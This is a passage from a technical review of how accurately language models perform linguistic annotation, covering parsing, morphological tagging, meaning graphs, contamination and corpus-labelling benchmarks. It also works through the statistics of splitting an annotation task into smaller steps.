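Their scores are also precise. With a design effect based on the same assumed correlation of 0.05 as for Coppola's test, the 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss's LAS is about 64.7% plus or minus 0.8 points. On this treebank, with this prompt, the models got about one word in three wrong and Stanza about one in eight. Both models are well behind the best current models, which might do considerably better.

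Some of the gap between the language models and Stanza comes from relation labels. When Stanza finds the right head, it also names the right relation 97% of the time, compared with 86% for gpt-oss and 83% for Qwen. The prompt lists the basic UD relations but only a few of their subtypes, and the scoring requires the exact subtype. One subtype missing from the prompt, *nmod:unmarked*, accounts for 111 words in the test set, and neither model labeled any of them correctly from instructions alone. This is hard to call a failure of grammatical analysis, because the models couldn't have known from the prompt that the treebank uses the label, but a linguist who needs it would still have to add it by hand.

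Including the same three parsed sentences as examples in every prompt raised LAS to 67.3% for gpt-oss and 65.3% for Qwen. Choosing three examples similar in meaning to the test sentence raised it to 70.5% for both. The best method chose examples of similar length with a similar pattern of word classes, and reached 72.4% for gpt-oss and 73.2% for Qwen. It beat choosing by meaning by 1.9 points for gpt-oss (95% interval 1.1 to 2.7) and 2.7 points for Qwen (2.0 to 3.4), differences too small to detect in a test of 25 sentences.

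The best method still finished about 15 points behind Stanza. It also needs a supervised tagger and the treebank's parsed training sentences to choose from, and anyone who has those could train a parser instead. Asking the models to reason before answering was less dependable, since it helped gpt-oss but hurt Qwen.

Scores also varied widely between constructions. Even with the best examples, gpt-oss got 78% of subjects right but only 44% of copulas, such as the *is* in "she is a doctor". Qwen got 80% of subjects and 53% of copulas right.

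### Reading a score of 12%

These results make one of Coppola's findings look odd. Besides testing tagging and prepositional phrases, Coppola had GPT-4o produce full dependency parses. It scored 12.4% UAS and 7.9% LAS, while the Stanford parser scored 91.3% and 88.6%. Coppola concludes that language models cannot produce exact structures and that a hand-written grammar is therefore necessary.

GPT-4o's 12.4% is far below the 29.6% that the best blind rule scores on German test sentences, and close to the 9.6% that random trees score there. The German sentences average about 17 tokens, as Coppola's do, so they are a fairer comparison than the English Web Treebank, whose many very short sentences make its 34.4% baseline too high. The small sample doesn't explain GPT-4o's low score. Even if the 436 tokens carried only as much information as 48 independent ones, the 95% interval would end at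 about 25%, still below the blind rule's score.

A model with no grammatical ability could beat this score by linking each word to the next. GPT-4o clearly had some, since about 90% of the word-class tags in the same answers matched the reference. Two years earlier, the weaker GPT-3.5 had found 40% of heads in the Penn Treebank, although Lin and colleagues discarded its malformed answers. Coppola reports that GPT-4o produced parses that broke the rules for trees and assigned heads inconsistently.

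The most likely explanation is an error in the output format or the word numbering. Suppose a model parses "She saw the man with the telescope" perfectly but counts the words from zero, while the scorer counts from one. *She* should depend on word 2, *saw*, but the model writes 1. The other heads are also off by one, except the root's, which is always 0, so the perfect parse gets a UAS of 1/7, or 14%.

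This is an inference from the scores, and Coppola's experiment may have failed in some other way. An easy check would be to shift all the head numbers in the raw answers by one and see whether the score jumps. Either way, 12.4% is weak evidence that models cannot parse. Small tests can also understate competence, and a blind baseline would have revealed the problem here in a few minutes.

### Fourteen features at once in Arabic

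Arabic is a harder test because a single written word can contain several grammatical pieces. The word for "your homeland", for example, is a noun with a possessive pronoun attached. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tested four models on tagging and parsing. For tagging, the models had to label each word in 1,963 newspaper sentences with its word class and 13 other features, such as gender, case and attached particles. The prompt listed every feature and its permitted values. For parsing, the models analysed 1,918 sentences from texts ranging from the Quran to modern news.

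| | All 14 features right | Average per feature | Parsing LAS, text already split | Parsing LAS, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 13.9% | 83.1% | 26.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 89.9% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.8% | 93.0% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with ten examples | 86.6% | 98.5% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Best supervised tool | 96.3% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 86.0% |

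Gemini 3 Flash gets each feature right 93% of the time on average, but it gets all 14 features of a word right only 49% of the time. The second figure is lower because a single error makes the whole word count as wrong. If errors on different features were independent, multiplying the 14 separate accuracies would give 36%. The actual figure is higher because Gemini's errors tend to fall on the same words.

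The relevant accuracy figure depends on the research. A linguist counting feminine nouns needs only word class and gender, which Gemini got right 92.5% and 91.6% of the time, but someone building a fully annotated corpus would have to correct about half the words. Some of the errors seem to come from unclear notation. The prompt allows both "0" and "na" for a missing prefix, and the question prefix is nearly always missing. Gemini labeled it incorrectly for 5% of words without examples and 0.1% with them.

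The last two columns show how much a parsing score can depend on whether the text was divided beforehand. When the models received raw text, they first had to separate the pieces of each word. For example, they had to split the word for "our library" into "library" and "our" and restore the noun's usual last letter. This extra step lowered Gemini's score by 10 points and the supervised parser's by only 3. The English scores of Afridi and colleagues were also based on divided text, though English words are much easier to separate.

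Changing the annotation scheme mattered even more. On the newspaper sentences, Gemini's zero-shot LAS was 72.1% from raw text under an Arabic scheme with eight relations. Under UD, which has more than 30, it was 54.7%, even though the text was already split. The UD prompt also asked for tags and 12 other features in the same answer, so the scheme may not be the only cause. Still, neither number alone represents Gemini's accuracy at parsing Arabic.

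The UD test also checks, on a large scale, the idea that models tag almost perfectly. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right word class to 92.6% of 74,125 tokens, which leaves about 5,500 errors. Arabic is harder than English and stronger models are available, but this accuracy is close to the 89.6% and 91.1% that Coppola treated as underestimates.

### What the examples cost

With ten solved examples, Gemini came close to the supervised tools and overtook the existing version of the supervised parser, which scored 87.5% on text already split and 84.8% on raw text. Adel and colleagues found that this version gave every parse exactly one root, although 545 of the 1,918 reference parses have several. When they removed the restriction, without retraining the parser, it moved back ahead of Gemini. Whether a language model matches supervised tools therefore depends on how carefully the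 tools are set up.

The examples also required many sentences that people had already annotated. For each test sentence, a program searched the training data for the ten sentences that shared the most letter sequences with it. Over the whole test set, it selected about half of the 15,000 tagged training sentences and about two thirds of the 9,397 parsed ones. Prompting Gemini on the test sets cost more than $200 and was at least a thousand times slower than using the supervised tools, which are free.

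Fewer or less carefully chosen examples still help. In trials on separate sentences, a single random example raised the share of words that Qwen3 tagged completely correctly from 14% to 45%. Ten random examples raised it to 66%, and the ten most similar ones to 78%. Besides the format, Qwen3 must have learned from the content of the examples how the scheme treats particular words and constructions. The ten least similar examples show the same format, but they raised the score to only 24% or 29%, depending on the measure of similarity.

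These drawbacks matter most for languages with little annotated text, where retrieval may be impossible. *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero, 2026) tested older models on Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, using a scheme with about 60 tags. With instructions alone, GPT-4o tagged 82% of words correctly in Greek, 77% in Armenian, 76% in Georgian and 37% in Syriac. With 500 annotated words from the same text in the prompt, it reached 96%, 86%, 80% and 86%.

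A supervised tagger trained on 5,000 words got 45% to 55% right, so GPT-4o was the better choice for a project with only that much annotated text. The same kind of tagger had passed 92% with larger corpora in earlier work on Armenian, Georgian and Syriac. Each test text was only about 300 words long, so the Greek score has a margin of error of about four points either way. Giving a model examples doesn't always help. Mistral Large's score in Greek fell from 82% to 61% when it was given five.

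The Syriac score has the same problem as Coppola's parsing score. Almost half of the Syriac test words combine several units, and the model had to mark the boundaries between units with a special symbol inside a table. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues checked some of the answers and found that mishandled symbols often misaligned the table, so the scorer compared labels with the wrong words. The 37% score therefore reflects both analysis and layout errors, and the brief check doesn't show how much each contributed.

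### Graphs of meaning

Meaning is harder to annotate than sentence structure. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, with events and participants as nodes and their roles as links. *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now outdated, on producing AMR graphs. This was another small test, with 30 sentences graded by hand. GPT-4's graphs all had the right general form, but no model produced a fully acceptable graph without examples. By the rule of three, a model with no successes in 30 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 10%. With five examples, GPT-4 succeeded on about one sentence in ten.

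A much larger test from September 2026 suggests that newer models still have trouble with this kind of task. *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026) used a related type of graph, Minimal Recursion Semantics, generated by a large hand-written grammar of English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 each received three solved examples and then analysed 998 sentences. Sonnet matched the reference graph exactly for 0.6% of them and Opus for 1.4%. The grammar's own parser matched 50.5%, but it had an unfair advantage because the reference graphs come from the same grammar and its ranking component had been trained on these sentences.

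Exact match is strict, since one wrong name makes the whole graph count as wrong. The F1 score, which gives credit for each correct concept and link, was 57.2% for Sonnet, 65.5% for Opus and 91.0% for the parser. The models usually chose the right word but missed the grammar's exact name for it. For example, they wrote the general code for *find* where the grammar has a separate code for finding something to be the case. The prompt did not include the grammar's list of names, and a human expert without that list would have made similar mistakes.

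Wrong names were only part of the problem. Opus recovered only 84% of the links between concepts it had named correctly, compared with 95% for the parser. Dan also tried more examples and longer reasoning, but neither closed the gap.

Dan's blind baselines make Opus's result look weaker. Opus scored 79.0 on Smatch, the usual score for AMR, but the reference graphs scored 79.2 after Dan replaced every concept name with nonsense. One fixed graph, submitted for every sentence, scored 33.1. Ettinger and colleagues, who had no such baseline, had reported Smatch scores of about 50 for GPT-4 with five examples and hand-corrected formatting, and 75 to 79 for a supervised parser. If a fixed graph scores similarly on AMR, GPT-4 was closer to the bottom of the scale than 50 out of 100 suggests.

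The models were much better at producing sentences from graphs than graphs from sentences. When Dan gave Opus a graph and asked for the sentence, Opus did better than a system trained on 72,000 graph–sentence pairs. So a model that can interpret an annotation well may still be unable to produce it, and asking a model to explain a few annotated sentences is a poor test of whether it can annotate.

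### Test sentences the models may have seen

Standard treebanks are public, so a model's training data may include their test sentences and reference labels, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model could score well by reproducing those labels and then do worse on a linguist's unpublished corpus.

To check for contamination, Ezquerro and colleagues tested the models on a few hundred recent New York Times articles, for which no annotations had existed online when the models were trained. Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.8%, down from about 41% on the treebank after repair, but the blind rule that had been best for English also fell, from 34.4% to 20.2%. The news sentences were longer, which lowers every method's score. Llama's lead over the best blind rule on each set shrank from 6.7 points to 4.5. They found no sign that contamination had inflated their results.

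This check has two weaknesses. A supervised parser produced the reference parses, so the scores measure agreement with another program. The models' treebank scores were also too low for contamination to have raised them much. If Llama had memorised the answers, it would have scored well above 40%.

Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, looked for contamination in a different way. When they trained several models on the English Web Treebank, the models tagged words accurately almost from the start, while their accuracy on heads and relations rose gradually. Adding the test sentences to the training data raised LAS by 2.3 to 5.2 points, which suggests that the models had not already memorised those parses. Tagging accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, but it had less room to improve.

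Matsuda and colleagues concluded that the models had probably encountered the tagging task before, but found no evidence that they had seen the parses. Early skill at tagging doesn't prove that a model saw these particular tags, because grammar books, dictionaries and countless web pages also label words as nouns and verbs, though hardly any give the number of each word's head. The experiments also covered smaller models than the ones Afridi and colleagues tested, so they can't rule out contamination in the larger models.

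Contamination usually raises scores, so it can't explain why the models fall 20 points or more behind supervised parsers. It is a greater concern when scores are high, and most of all for tagging, where they are highest. Testing a claim of near-perfect tagging requires text whose labels have never been online.

Testing on new sentences solves only part of the problem, because the annotation schemes are public. UD and the Penn Treebank have published guidelines full of worked examples, and a model can use whatever it learned from them to annotate new sentences. When a linguist has just defined a category for one study, there are no such guidelines to learn from, and the model can rely only on the description in the prompt. A treebank score therefore gives little idea of how well the model will annotate that category.

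## Tests on single categories from linguists' own corpora

A linguist who has defined a category for one study can test a model on that category. The linguist searches a corpus for the word or construction and labels a sample of the results by hand. The model receives one instance at a time, with some surrounding text and a written description of the categories, and chooses a label. The share of its labels that match the linguist's is its accuracy for that category in the kind of text the linguist works on.

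The model has much less to do in these tests than in parsing. Someone has already found and marked each instance, so the model makes one choice, usually from a short list. Scores are often above 95%.

### Nine tasks in English

Tichý and colleagues published a large collection of these tests as a benchmark in November 2026. They ran 48 models on nine tasks, producing more than 400,000 labels in 293 runs. They chose tasks that conventional software did not handle reliably and for which they had hand-labelled data, often from their own research. They also had to know each task well enough to write instructions like those for a human annotator.

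In one task, the models sort *-ing* clauses from Guardian news reports into three types: those with no subject of their own ("Speaking to ABC News, the governor said"), those that follow a preposition ("by removing the jacket"), and those with their own subject ("with debris washing up on beaches"). In another, the models classify a Middle English spelling as a form of *loaf*, *man*, *meat*, *son* or some other word. The spelling *loues*, for example, could be a form of *loaf* or *love*.

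| Task | Items | Best accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of *like* in conversation | 115 | about 95% | human experts 98% |
| Types of adverbial *-ing* clause | 318 | about 98% | none |
| Modern spelling for Early Modern English words | 7,489 | 98.0% | older software 46%, on other texts |
| Correcting learners' *in*, *on* and *at* | 1,284 | 93.6% | none |
| Word classes in Late Modern English letters | 5,681 | about 97% | older software 94.3%, on the same letters |
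| Middle English noun senses | not stated | over 99% | two humans, 93% and 99% |
| Old English lemmas (dictionary forms) | 2,846 | 98.7% | older software 68% and 72%, on other texts |
| Singular or plural in Old English nouns | not stated | about 98% | older software about 90%, on nouns in general |
| Positive or negative film reviews | not stated | 95.3% | none |

A program that always gave the most common answer would do far worse. It would score 35% on *like*, 68% on the *-ing* clauses, and 74% on the spelling task, where it would leave every word unchanged and 5,548 of the 7,489 words need no change. The 46% for older software is a poor comparison, because a tool that scored 46% on these texts would do much worse than one that changed nothing. That figure must come from harder material or a stricter measure.

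The comparison for the Late Modern English letters is much better, because the older results come from the same 15 letters. CLAWS, a conventional tagger, got 94.3% of the tags right, and smaller language models trained for the task got 92.3%. The best model in the benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached about 97%. Its advantage was greatest on a letter by a lower-class woman with very nonstandard spelling. The top run tagged 96.3% of that letter correctly, compared with 84.2% for the best of the specially trained models and 77.4% for CLAWS. Conventional taggers are weakest on nonstandard text, and linguists who work on it have the most to gain from a language model.

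Only two of the nine tasks have a human score for comparison. On the Middle English nouns, the best models matched a professor in the field (99%) and beat an experienced postgraduate (93%). On *like*, the best models scored 95% and the experts 98%, which means about six errors in 115 rather than two. With so few items, the interval around the models' score runs from about 89% to 98%. The 95% is also the best of many runs, and picking the best run tends to overstate accuracy.

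The *like* sample also differs from ordinary conversation because it comes from a study that chose instances to cover all the functions. The four conversational uses appear 20 to 40 times each, while the ordinary verb and other literal uses, as in "I don't really like skype", appear only five times. A raw search for *like* would return very different proportions, and the accuracy might differ too.

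### 97% accuracy and 87% macro F1

On the Late Modern English letters, the best accuracy was about 97%, but the best macro F1 was about 87%. Macro F1 gives all 139 tags equal weight, though many are rare.

If a tag occurs once in the letters and the model gets it wrong, accuracy falls by 1/5,681, or 0.02 percentage points. Macro F1 falls by 1/139, or 0.7 points, because the tag's F1 is zero. Twenty such tags would lower accuracy by about a third of a point and macro F1 by 14 points, so a few errors on rare tags could produce the whole gap. The 97% is a fair guide for a linguist counting common nouns, but the letters contain too few instances of the rare tags to show how well the model handles them.

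Macro F1 isn't always lower. On the *-ing* clauses, both measures were about 98%, because the best run made only six errors and handled the rare type well too. But that type, the clauses with their own subject, has only 21 instances, and even getting all 21 right would be consistent with an error rate of up to 13%.

Tichý and colleagues also tried to improve the macro F1 on the letters by changing the prompt. One version included the full CLAWS guide, with its notes on ambiguous and rare tags, and another included a separate set of letters tagged by humans. Accuracy was about the same with both, but macro F1 was about 10% better with the tagged letters. Rare tags seem hard to apply from even a detailed description alone.

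### A dictionary that checks the answers

The model had help in several of these tests. The prompt included the grammatical case for the Old English nouns, and the title, dialect, genre and date of the text for the Middle English nouns. The model had the most help in the lemma task, where it has to name the dictionary form of a word, such as *cuman* ("come") for *com*. There, the prompt included the word class and some other grammatical information, and a separate program checked each answer against an Old English dictionary.

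Tichý and colleagues call this program a validator. It accepts any answer from the model that is a dictionary headword of the right word class. It also accepts trivial variants, such as differences in capitalization, and converts them to the standard form. Otherwise it looks for headwords with similar spellings, allowing for common variations in Old English, and prompts the model to try again with up to 30 of them as suggestions.

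The validator improved all 13 runs in which it was tested. The median gain was 6.5 points in accuracy and 20.5 in macro F1. Macro F1 rose more partly because each invented lemma had counted as an extra category with a score of zero. Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, had the largest gain in accuracy (12.7 points) but still finished behind the others.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
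|---|---|---|
| Automatic conversion only | 560 | 1 |
| Asking the model to try again | 2,155 | 219 |
| Total, out of 36,998 answers | 2,715 | 220 |

Converting variants carried almost no risk. Asking the model again also helped, though it spoiled one correct answer for every ten wrong ones it fixed. A correct answer can still prompt a second question, for instance because the dictionary lacks the headword or lists it under another word class. The validator also can't detect a real Old English word that is wrong in context.

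The best lemma score, 98.7%, came from a model used with a dictionary and grammatical labels from an annotated corpus. A linguist working on a language without those resources should expect a lower score. Across all the runs, accuracy on this task ranged from 69% to 99%, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

The benchmark can't show which model is best overall, because it covers only 198 of the 432 possible pairs of model and task, and only eight models were tested on all nine tasks. Tichý and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates when they compared families of models. Because of the cost, they tested two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, only on *like*. Both scored slightly lower than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with only 115 items, such a small difference is weak evidence that Flash is better at the task.

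The scores also exclude the work of finding the instances. For the *-ing* clauses, a linguist had identified all 318 by hand.

### When the same model gives different answers

Gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models that Afridi and colleagues used for parsing, scored 32% in one run on the spelling task, while most models scored above 97%. Instead of writing the modern spelling in the answer field, it often wrote a description such as "normalization" or "no_change". Sometimes the right spelling was in its explanation, which the scoring program didn't check. As with the misnumbered parses, the score is a poor measure of the model's ability, but here anyone who opened the output file would have seen the problem at once.

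Language models also vary from run to run. Tichý and colleagues tested three models on the *like* task at different settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well repeated runs of the same model agreed.

At temperatures up to 1, GLM-5.1 was 86% to 88% accurate, with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92 between runs. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was at most about 83% accurate, with a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80. If DeepSeek's runs used the five labels in roughly the same proportions as the human annotators, that kappa means two runs disagreed on about one instance in six. Two linguists using the same model, prompt and data would then get noticeably different datasets.

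Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels every time at the two lowest settings, yet its labels were worse than those of less consistent models. DeepSeek became slightly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, both DeepSeek runs failed completely and GLM gave no usable answer 28 times out of 345, mostly because the models no longer produced the required format. The makers' default settings were all in the stable range, so there is usually little reason to change them.

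The benchmark software asks each model to state its confidence in every answer, which could help a linguist who can't check every label find the doubtful ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the labels it gives 70% confidence are right, and the linguist can concentrate on the low-confidence labels. Tichý and colleagues show one run in which this worked and another in which the model was overconfident, so its confidence did not identify the problem items. A model's stated confidence therefore needs to be compared with its actual errors on a labelled sample before anyone relies on it.

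### Does this replace manual annotation?

Tichý and colleagues conclude that manual annotation would have been less efficient on all their tasks and only marginally more accurate on some. They don't extend this conclusion to every kind of annotation, and they expect difficulty with tasks that require splitting words into parts.

The claim about efficiency is plausible, since a model can label thousands of instances while a linguist does something else. But the paper doesn't report how long manual annotation took, so the claim is a judgement rather than a measurement. The average price per label ranged from $0.00002 to $0.28, depending on the model. At the higher price, labelling every word in a corpus of 100 million words would cost $28 million.

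The only direct evidence for the claim about accuracy comes from the two tasks with human scores. One was a tie, and on the other the experts made fewer than half as many errors. The process also still needs manual annotation, because without hand-labelled samples nobody would have known which models scored 99% on the Old English lemmas and which scored 69%.

### Filtering a Galician noun

Choosing a model by its accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice. In Galician, the noun *pobo* normally means "people", but under Spanish influence some speakers also use it for a town or village. In *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, Míguez-Rego (2026) wanted to find the "town or village" uses without reading all 6,293 examples from a corpus. The model would discard the clear cases of "people" and keep every example that might refer to a town or village, and a linguist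 would then check the ones it kept.

Three linguists, all native speakers, labelled 300 random examples, and the majority decided the reference label. They kept only 37 of the examples. Four Claude models from 2025 then labelled the same examples. The basic prompt illustrated each of three senses with two examples, and the longer one added 100 labelled examples, so neither was strictly zero-shot.

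| Model and prompt | Settlements missed, of 37 | Wrongly kept, of 263 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, basic | 14 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Sonnet 4, with 100 examples | 15 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, basic | 5 | 18 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with 100 examples | 7 | 19 | 91.3% |
| Opus 4, basic | 6 | 17 | 92.3% |
| Opus 4, with 100 examples | 1 | 26 | 91.0% |
| Opus 4.5, basic | 0 | 28 | 90.7% |
| Opus 4.5, with 100 examples | 0 | 11 | 96.3% |
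| Discarding everything | 37 | 0 | 87.7% |

With the basic prompt, Sonnet 4 is the most accurate of the four models and Opus 4.5 the least. But Sonnet 4 misses 14 of the 37 relevant examples, and a linguist who reviews only the model's selections won't see them. Opus 4.5 misses none but includes 28 irrelevant examples, which a linguist can dismiss in a few minutes. For this reason Míguez-Rego recommends F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Adding extra examples to the prompt helped Opus 4.5 a great deal but made both Sonnet models slightly worse.

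With the best setup, a linguist would need to read only 48 of the 300 examples. At the same rate, checking the full set would take about six hours instead of almost 37. Míguez-Rego says this loses no information, but 37 examples of settlements are too few to establish that. The model could be missing up to 7.8% of settlements, or about 60 of the roughly 776 in the full set.

The true rate could be even higher because of how Míguez-Rego wrote the prompt. Míguez-Rego revised the wording several times, until one of the older models found more than 95% of the settlements in the human consensus. That consensus exists only for the 300 test examples, so Míguez-Rego seems to have refined the prompt using difficult cases from the test itself. Testing the prompt on a new sample would settle this. Even with slightly lower recall, the method would still save time, and many linguists would accept that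 trade-off.

### An early test on apologies

*Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this design, in which GPT-4 annotated apologies containing *sorry* in British conversations. The model had to mark up to five elements in each passage, including who was apologising, to whom and why. The prompt was few-shot, with ten solved examples, and the model is now long out of date.

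GPT-4 annotated 92.7% of 1,000 passages without error, compared with 95.4% for a trained human. One of the researchers judged both sets of annotations, rather than comparing them with labels prepared in advance.

The smaller tests gave quite different results. GPT-4 got 98% of 100 passages right in the last round of work on the prompt, then 84% of 50 passages in a comparison with GPT-3.5, and finally 92.7% of the full 1,000. At the 98% rate, it would have made 20 errors in the full set, but it made 73.

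GPT-4 had most trouble recognising when *sorry* was not an apology, as in "I'm very sorry to hear that". It wrongly marked 28 of 98 such passages as apologies, while the human wrongly marked 11. In 20 of the 28, the speaker was reporting somebody else's apology. Yu and colleagues suggest that the prompt wasn't clear enough about reported speech. The prompt was arguably misleading, because one of its ten examples treats "I'm terribly sorry" as an apology in a report of what other people say, and the model may have followed that example.

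### Metaphors and discourse relations

Scores fall when the model has to find the instances itself. Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor identification using large language models*, gave ten models complete film reviews and asked them to tag every metaphorical expression. The 94 reviews contain about 59,000 words and 2,599 metaphors, many longer than one word, such as "a sunken ship of a movie".

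With instructions alone, OpenAI's o3 had a median F1 of 0.73. Giving it the human annotators' full codebook raised this only to 0.74, and adding solved examples with explanations raised it to 0.76. The best result, 0.79, came from a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, after training on four fifths of the reviews. The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85, but kappa and F1 are different measures, so the size of the gap between humans and models is uncertain.

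An F1 of 0.73 isn't directly comparable with an accuracy of 95% either. F1 ignores the words that both the model and the humans left untagged, which are most of the words in a film review. Suppose the average metaphor is two words long, so that about 5,200 of the 59,000 words are metaphorical. A model with precision and recall of 0.73 would miss about 1,400 of those words and wrongly tag about 1,400 others, but its accuracy over all the words would still be about 95%. The contrast between this study and the benchmark therefore comes partly from the choice of measure. But a linguist who wants a list of metaphors would still find about a quarter of the tagged words wrong and about a quarter of the metaphorical words missing.

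A model can score low even when the instances to label are selected in advance. In *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim, 2025), Claude Opus 4.0 received pairs of text segments and chose one of 17 discourse relations for each pair. These are logical links between parts of a text, such as cause, contrast or purpose. Without solved examples, the model was right 40.9% of the time. Always answering "elaboration", the most common relation, would have scored about 23%, and a model trained on the task scored 67.5%.

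Adding four solved examples made no difference, and adding eight lowered the score to 34.7%. On six of the relations, including concession and explanation, the F1 was below 0.15. The test was demanding because it covered 16 languages and merged six theories of discourse into one set of labels, but English alone was no easier (40.4%). Stronger models have come out since and might do better.

The prompt in that test supplied a list of labels. Fuller definitions might have helped, but there is some evidence that they wouldn't have helped enough. *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (2025) reports a test of 40 combinations of model and prompt on 126 examples from the annotation manual of a well-known discourse corpus. None of the combinations was good enough to annotate a dataset automatically, although at least one of the prompts gave a definition and an example for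 each relation.

Work outside linguistics has found similar results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models had to choose one label for each item from a fixed list. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 64% to 69% across five datasets when they answered directly. Asking them to reason step by step slightly lowered all four averages. Scores on individual datasets ranged from 43% to 87%.

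### Why the scores are higher than for parsing

None of these studies gave the same model the same text as both a labelling task and a parsing task, so any explanation is partly a guess. Better models explain some of the difference, since the benchmark includes many that are newer than those in the parsing tests, but they can't explain all of it. Gemini 3 Flash had the best runs on both the *-ing* clauses (about 98%) and the Old English lemmas (about 99%). Although Old English is not an easy language, the same model did worse when Adel and colleagues had it parse Arabic without examples, getting 78% of the heads and relations right even though the words were already split.

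A short list of labels makes the choice easier, but the length of the list can't be decisive. There are five labels for *like*, while each word in a 17-word sentence has 17 possible heads, counting the root, and more than 30 possible relations. Yet models did very well with 139 tags for the letters and with thousands of possible Old English lemmas, and badly with 17 discourse relations.

Making one decision at a time probably matters more. The model doesn't have to number the words or keep its answers consistent with each other, and a mistake on one instance can't affect the next. This removes a type of error that lowered the parsing scores, but it doesn't help with decisions that are difficult in themselves, as the results on discourse relations show.

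Explaining the conventions in the prompt should also help. The parsing prompts mostly named their labels, whereas the prompt for *like* led the model through a series of decisions. But the metaphor codebook barely helped, and models given full guidelines still did far worse than the experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Written rules seem to help most when they refer to something visible in the text, such as whether a clause has its own subject.

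The apology study comes closest to a controlled comparison because it used the same model, passages and prompt for every element. GPT-4's F1 was 99.95% for the word *sorry* and 95% for the person apologising, who is nearly always *I*. It was 92% for the reason and 90% for the person receiving the apology, which can take almost any form. Yu and colleagues also link high scores to fixed wording. The human annotator's lowest score was 89%, for the reason, so part of the difficulty comes from the category rather than the model.

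## Experiments that split an annotation task into subtasks

Models seem to do better when they choose one label for one marked word than when they parse a whole sentence, so an obvious idea is to break a large annotation task into small ones. Coppola's plan to have a language model resolve ambiguities before a grammar runs is one example. Researchers call this decomposition, but they use the word for at least four procedures, which the telescope sentence can illustrate:

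- Separate prompts for separate labels. One prompt asks for the nouns in "She saw the man with the telescope", another for the verbs, and another for the prepositions.
- Ordered steps within one prompt. The model tags all seven words, then gives their heads, then names the relations, all in one answer.
- A cascade. One prompt produces the tags, and a second prompt contains those tags and asks for the parse.
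- Directing the model to a known difficulty. A person or program picks out "with the telescope" and asks only what it modifies.

These procedures change different things, so a gain from one is weak evidence for the others. Separate prompts shorten the list of choices, while a cascade gives the model extra material that may be wrong. Pointing at the telescope phrase gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out.

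### What an early mistake costs

The second step of a cascade starts from whatever the first step produced, including its mistakes. Suppose the first step is right with probability a. Let p1 be the accuracy of the second step after a right first step, and p0 its accuracy after a wrong one. Then

final accuracy = a·p1 + (1 − a)·p0

Suppose a model decides attachments correctly 80% of the time when asked directly, 85% of the time when the prompt includes correct tags, and 50% of the time when the tags are wrong. If the tags are right 90% of the time, tagging first gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.815, slightly better than asking directly. If they are right only 70% of the time, the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.745, which is worse.

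The break-even point is where the two methods are equally accurate:

a = (direct accuracy − p0) ÷ (p1 − p0)

Here that is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. Splitting can't help, even with a perfect tagger, if the second step is no more accurate with correct tags than the direct method. If the second step is always wrong when the tag is wrong, p0 is zero and the tags in this example must be right 94% of the time.

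The relevant value of a can be lower than the tagging score. If an attachment depends on the tags of two words, and each tag is right 91% of the time (about Coppola's best score), then both are right about 83% of the time, assuming independent errors, which is below the break-even point.

A researcher can estimate p1 better by putting the reference tags into every prompt and measuring how much accuracy rises than by running the cascade and looking only at the sentences where the first step was right. Those sentences are probably easier than average, so the second step would have done well on them anyway.

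For supervised parsers, the gain from reference tags can be small. Matsuda and colleagues ran a parser called Hexatagger with and without them. With the tags, its LAS rose from 91.4% to 92.1% in English, and its UAS rose from 87.4% to 90.1% in Chinese. A parser trained on thousands of sentences can evidently infer most of the information the tags provide. A language model working from instructions may benefit more from tags, but it also has to produce them itself.

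### One prompt or several

Coppola's tagging results don't establish that splitting the task helps. The score was 89.6% within a full parse and 91.1% when the prompt asked only for tags. With 436 and 202 tokens, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +6 points, even if every token counts as an independent test.

The two scores may also come from different models, because Coppola is inconsistent about which model produced the 89.6%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether separate prompts help or hurt accuracy. If they raise tagging accuracy by 1.5 points, a test would need roughly 6,000 tokens for each prompting method to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and more if errors cluster within sentences.

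An older experiment on discourse relations was large enough to detect a moderate gain from splitting the task, but found none. In *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 1,463 pairs of text segments from the Wall Street Journal. No word such as *because* or *however* marked the relation between the segments, so the model had to infer it. The researchers compared a single question with three ways of splitting it.
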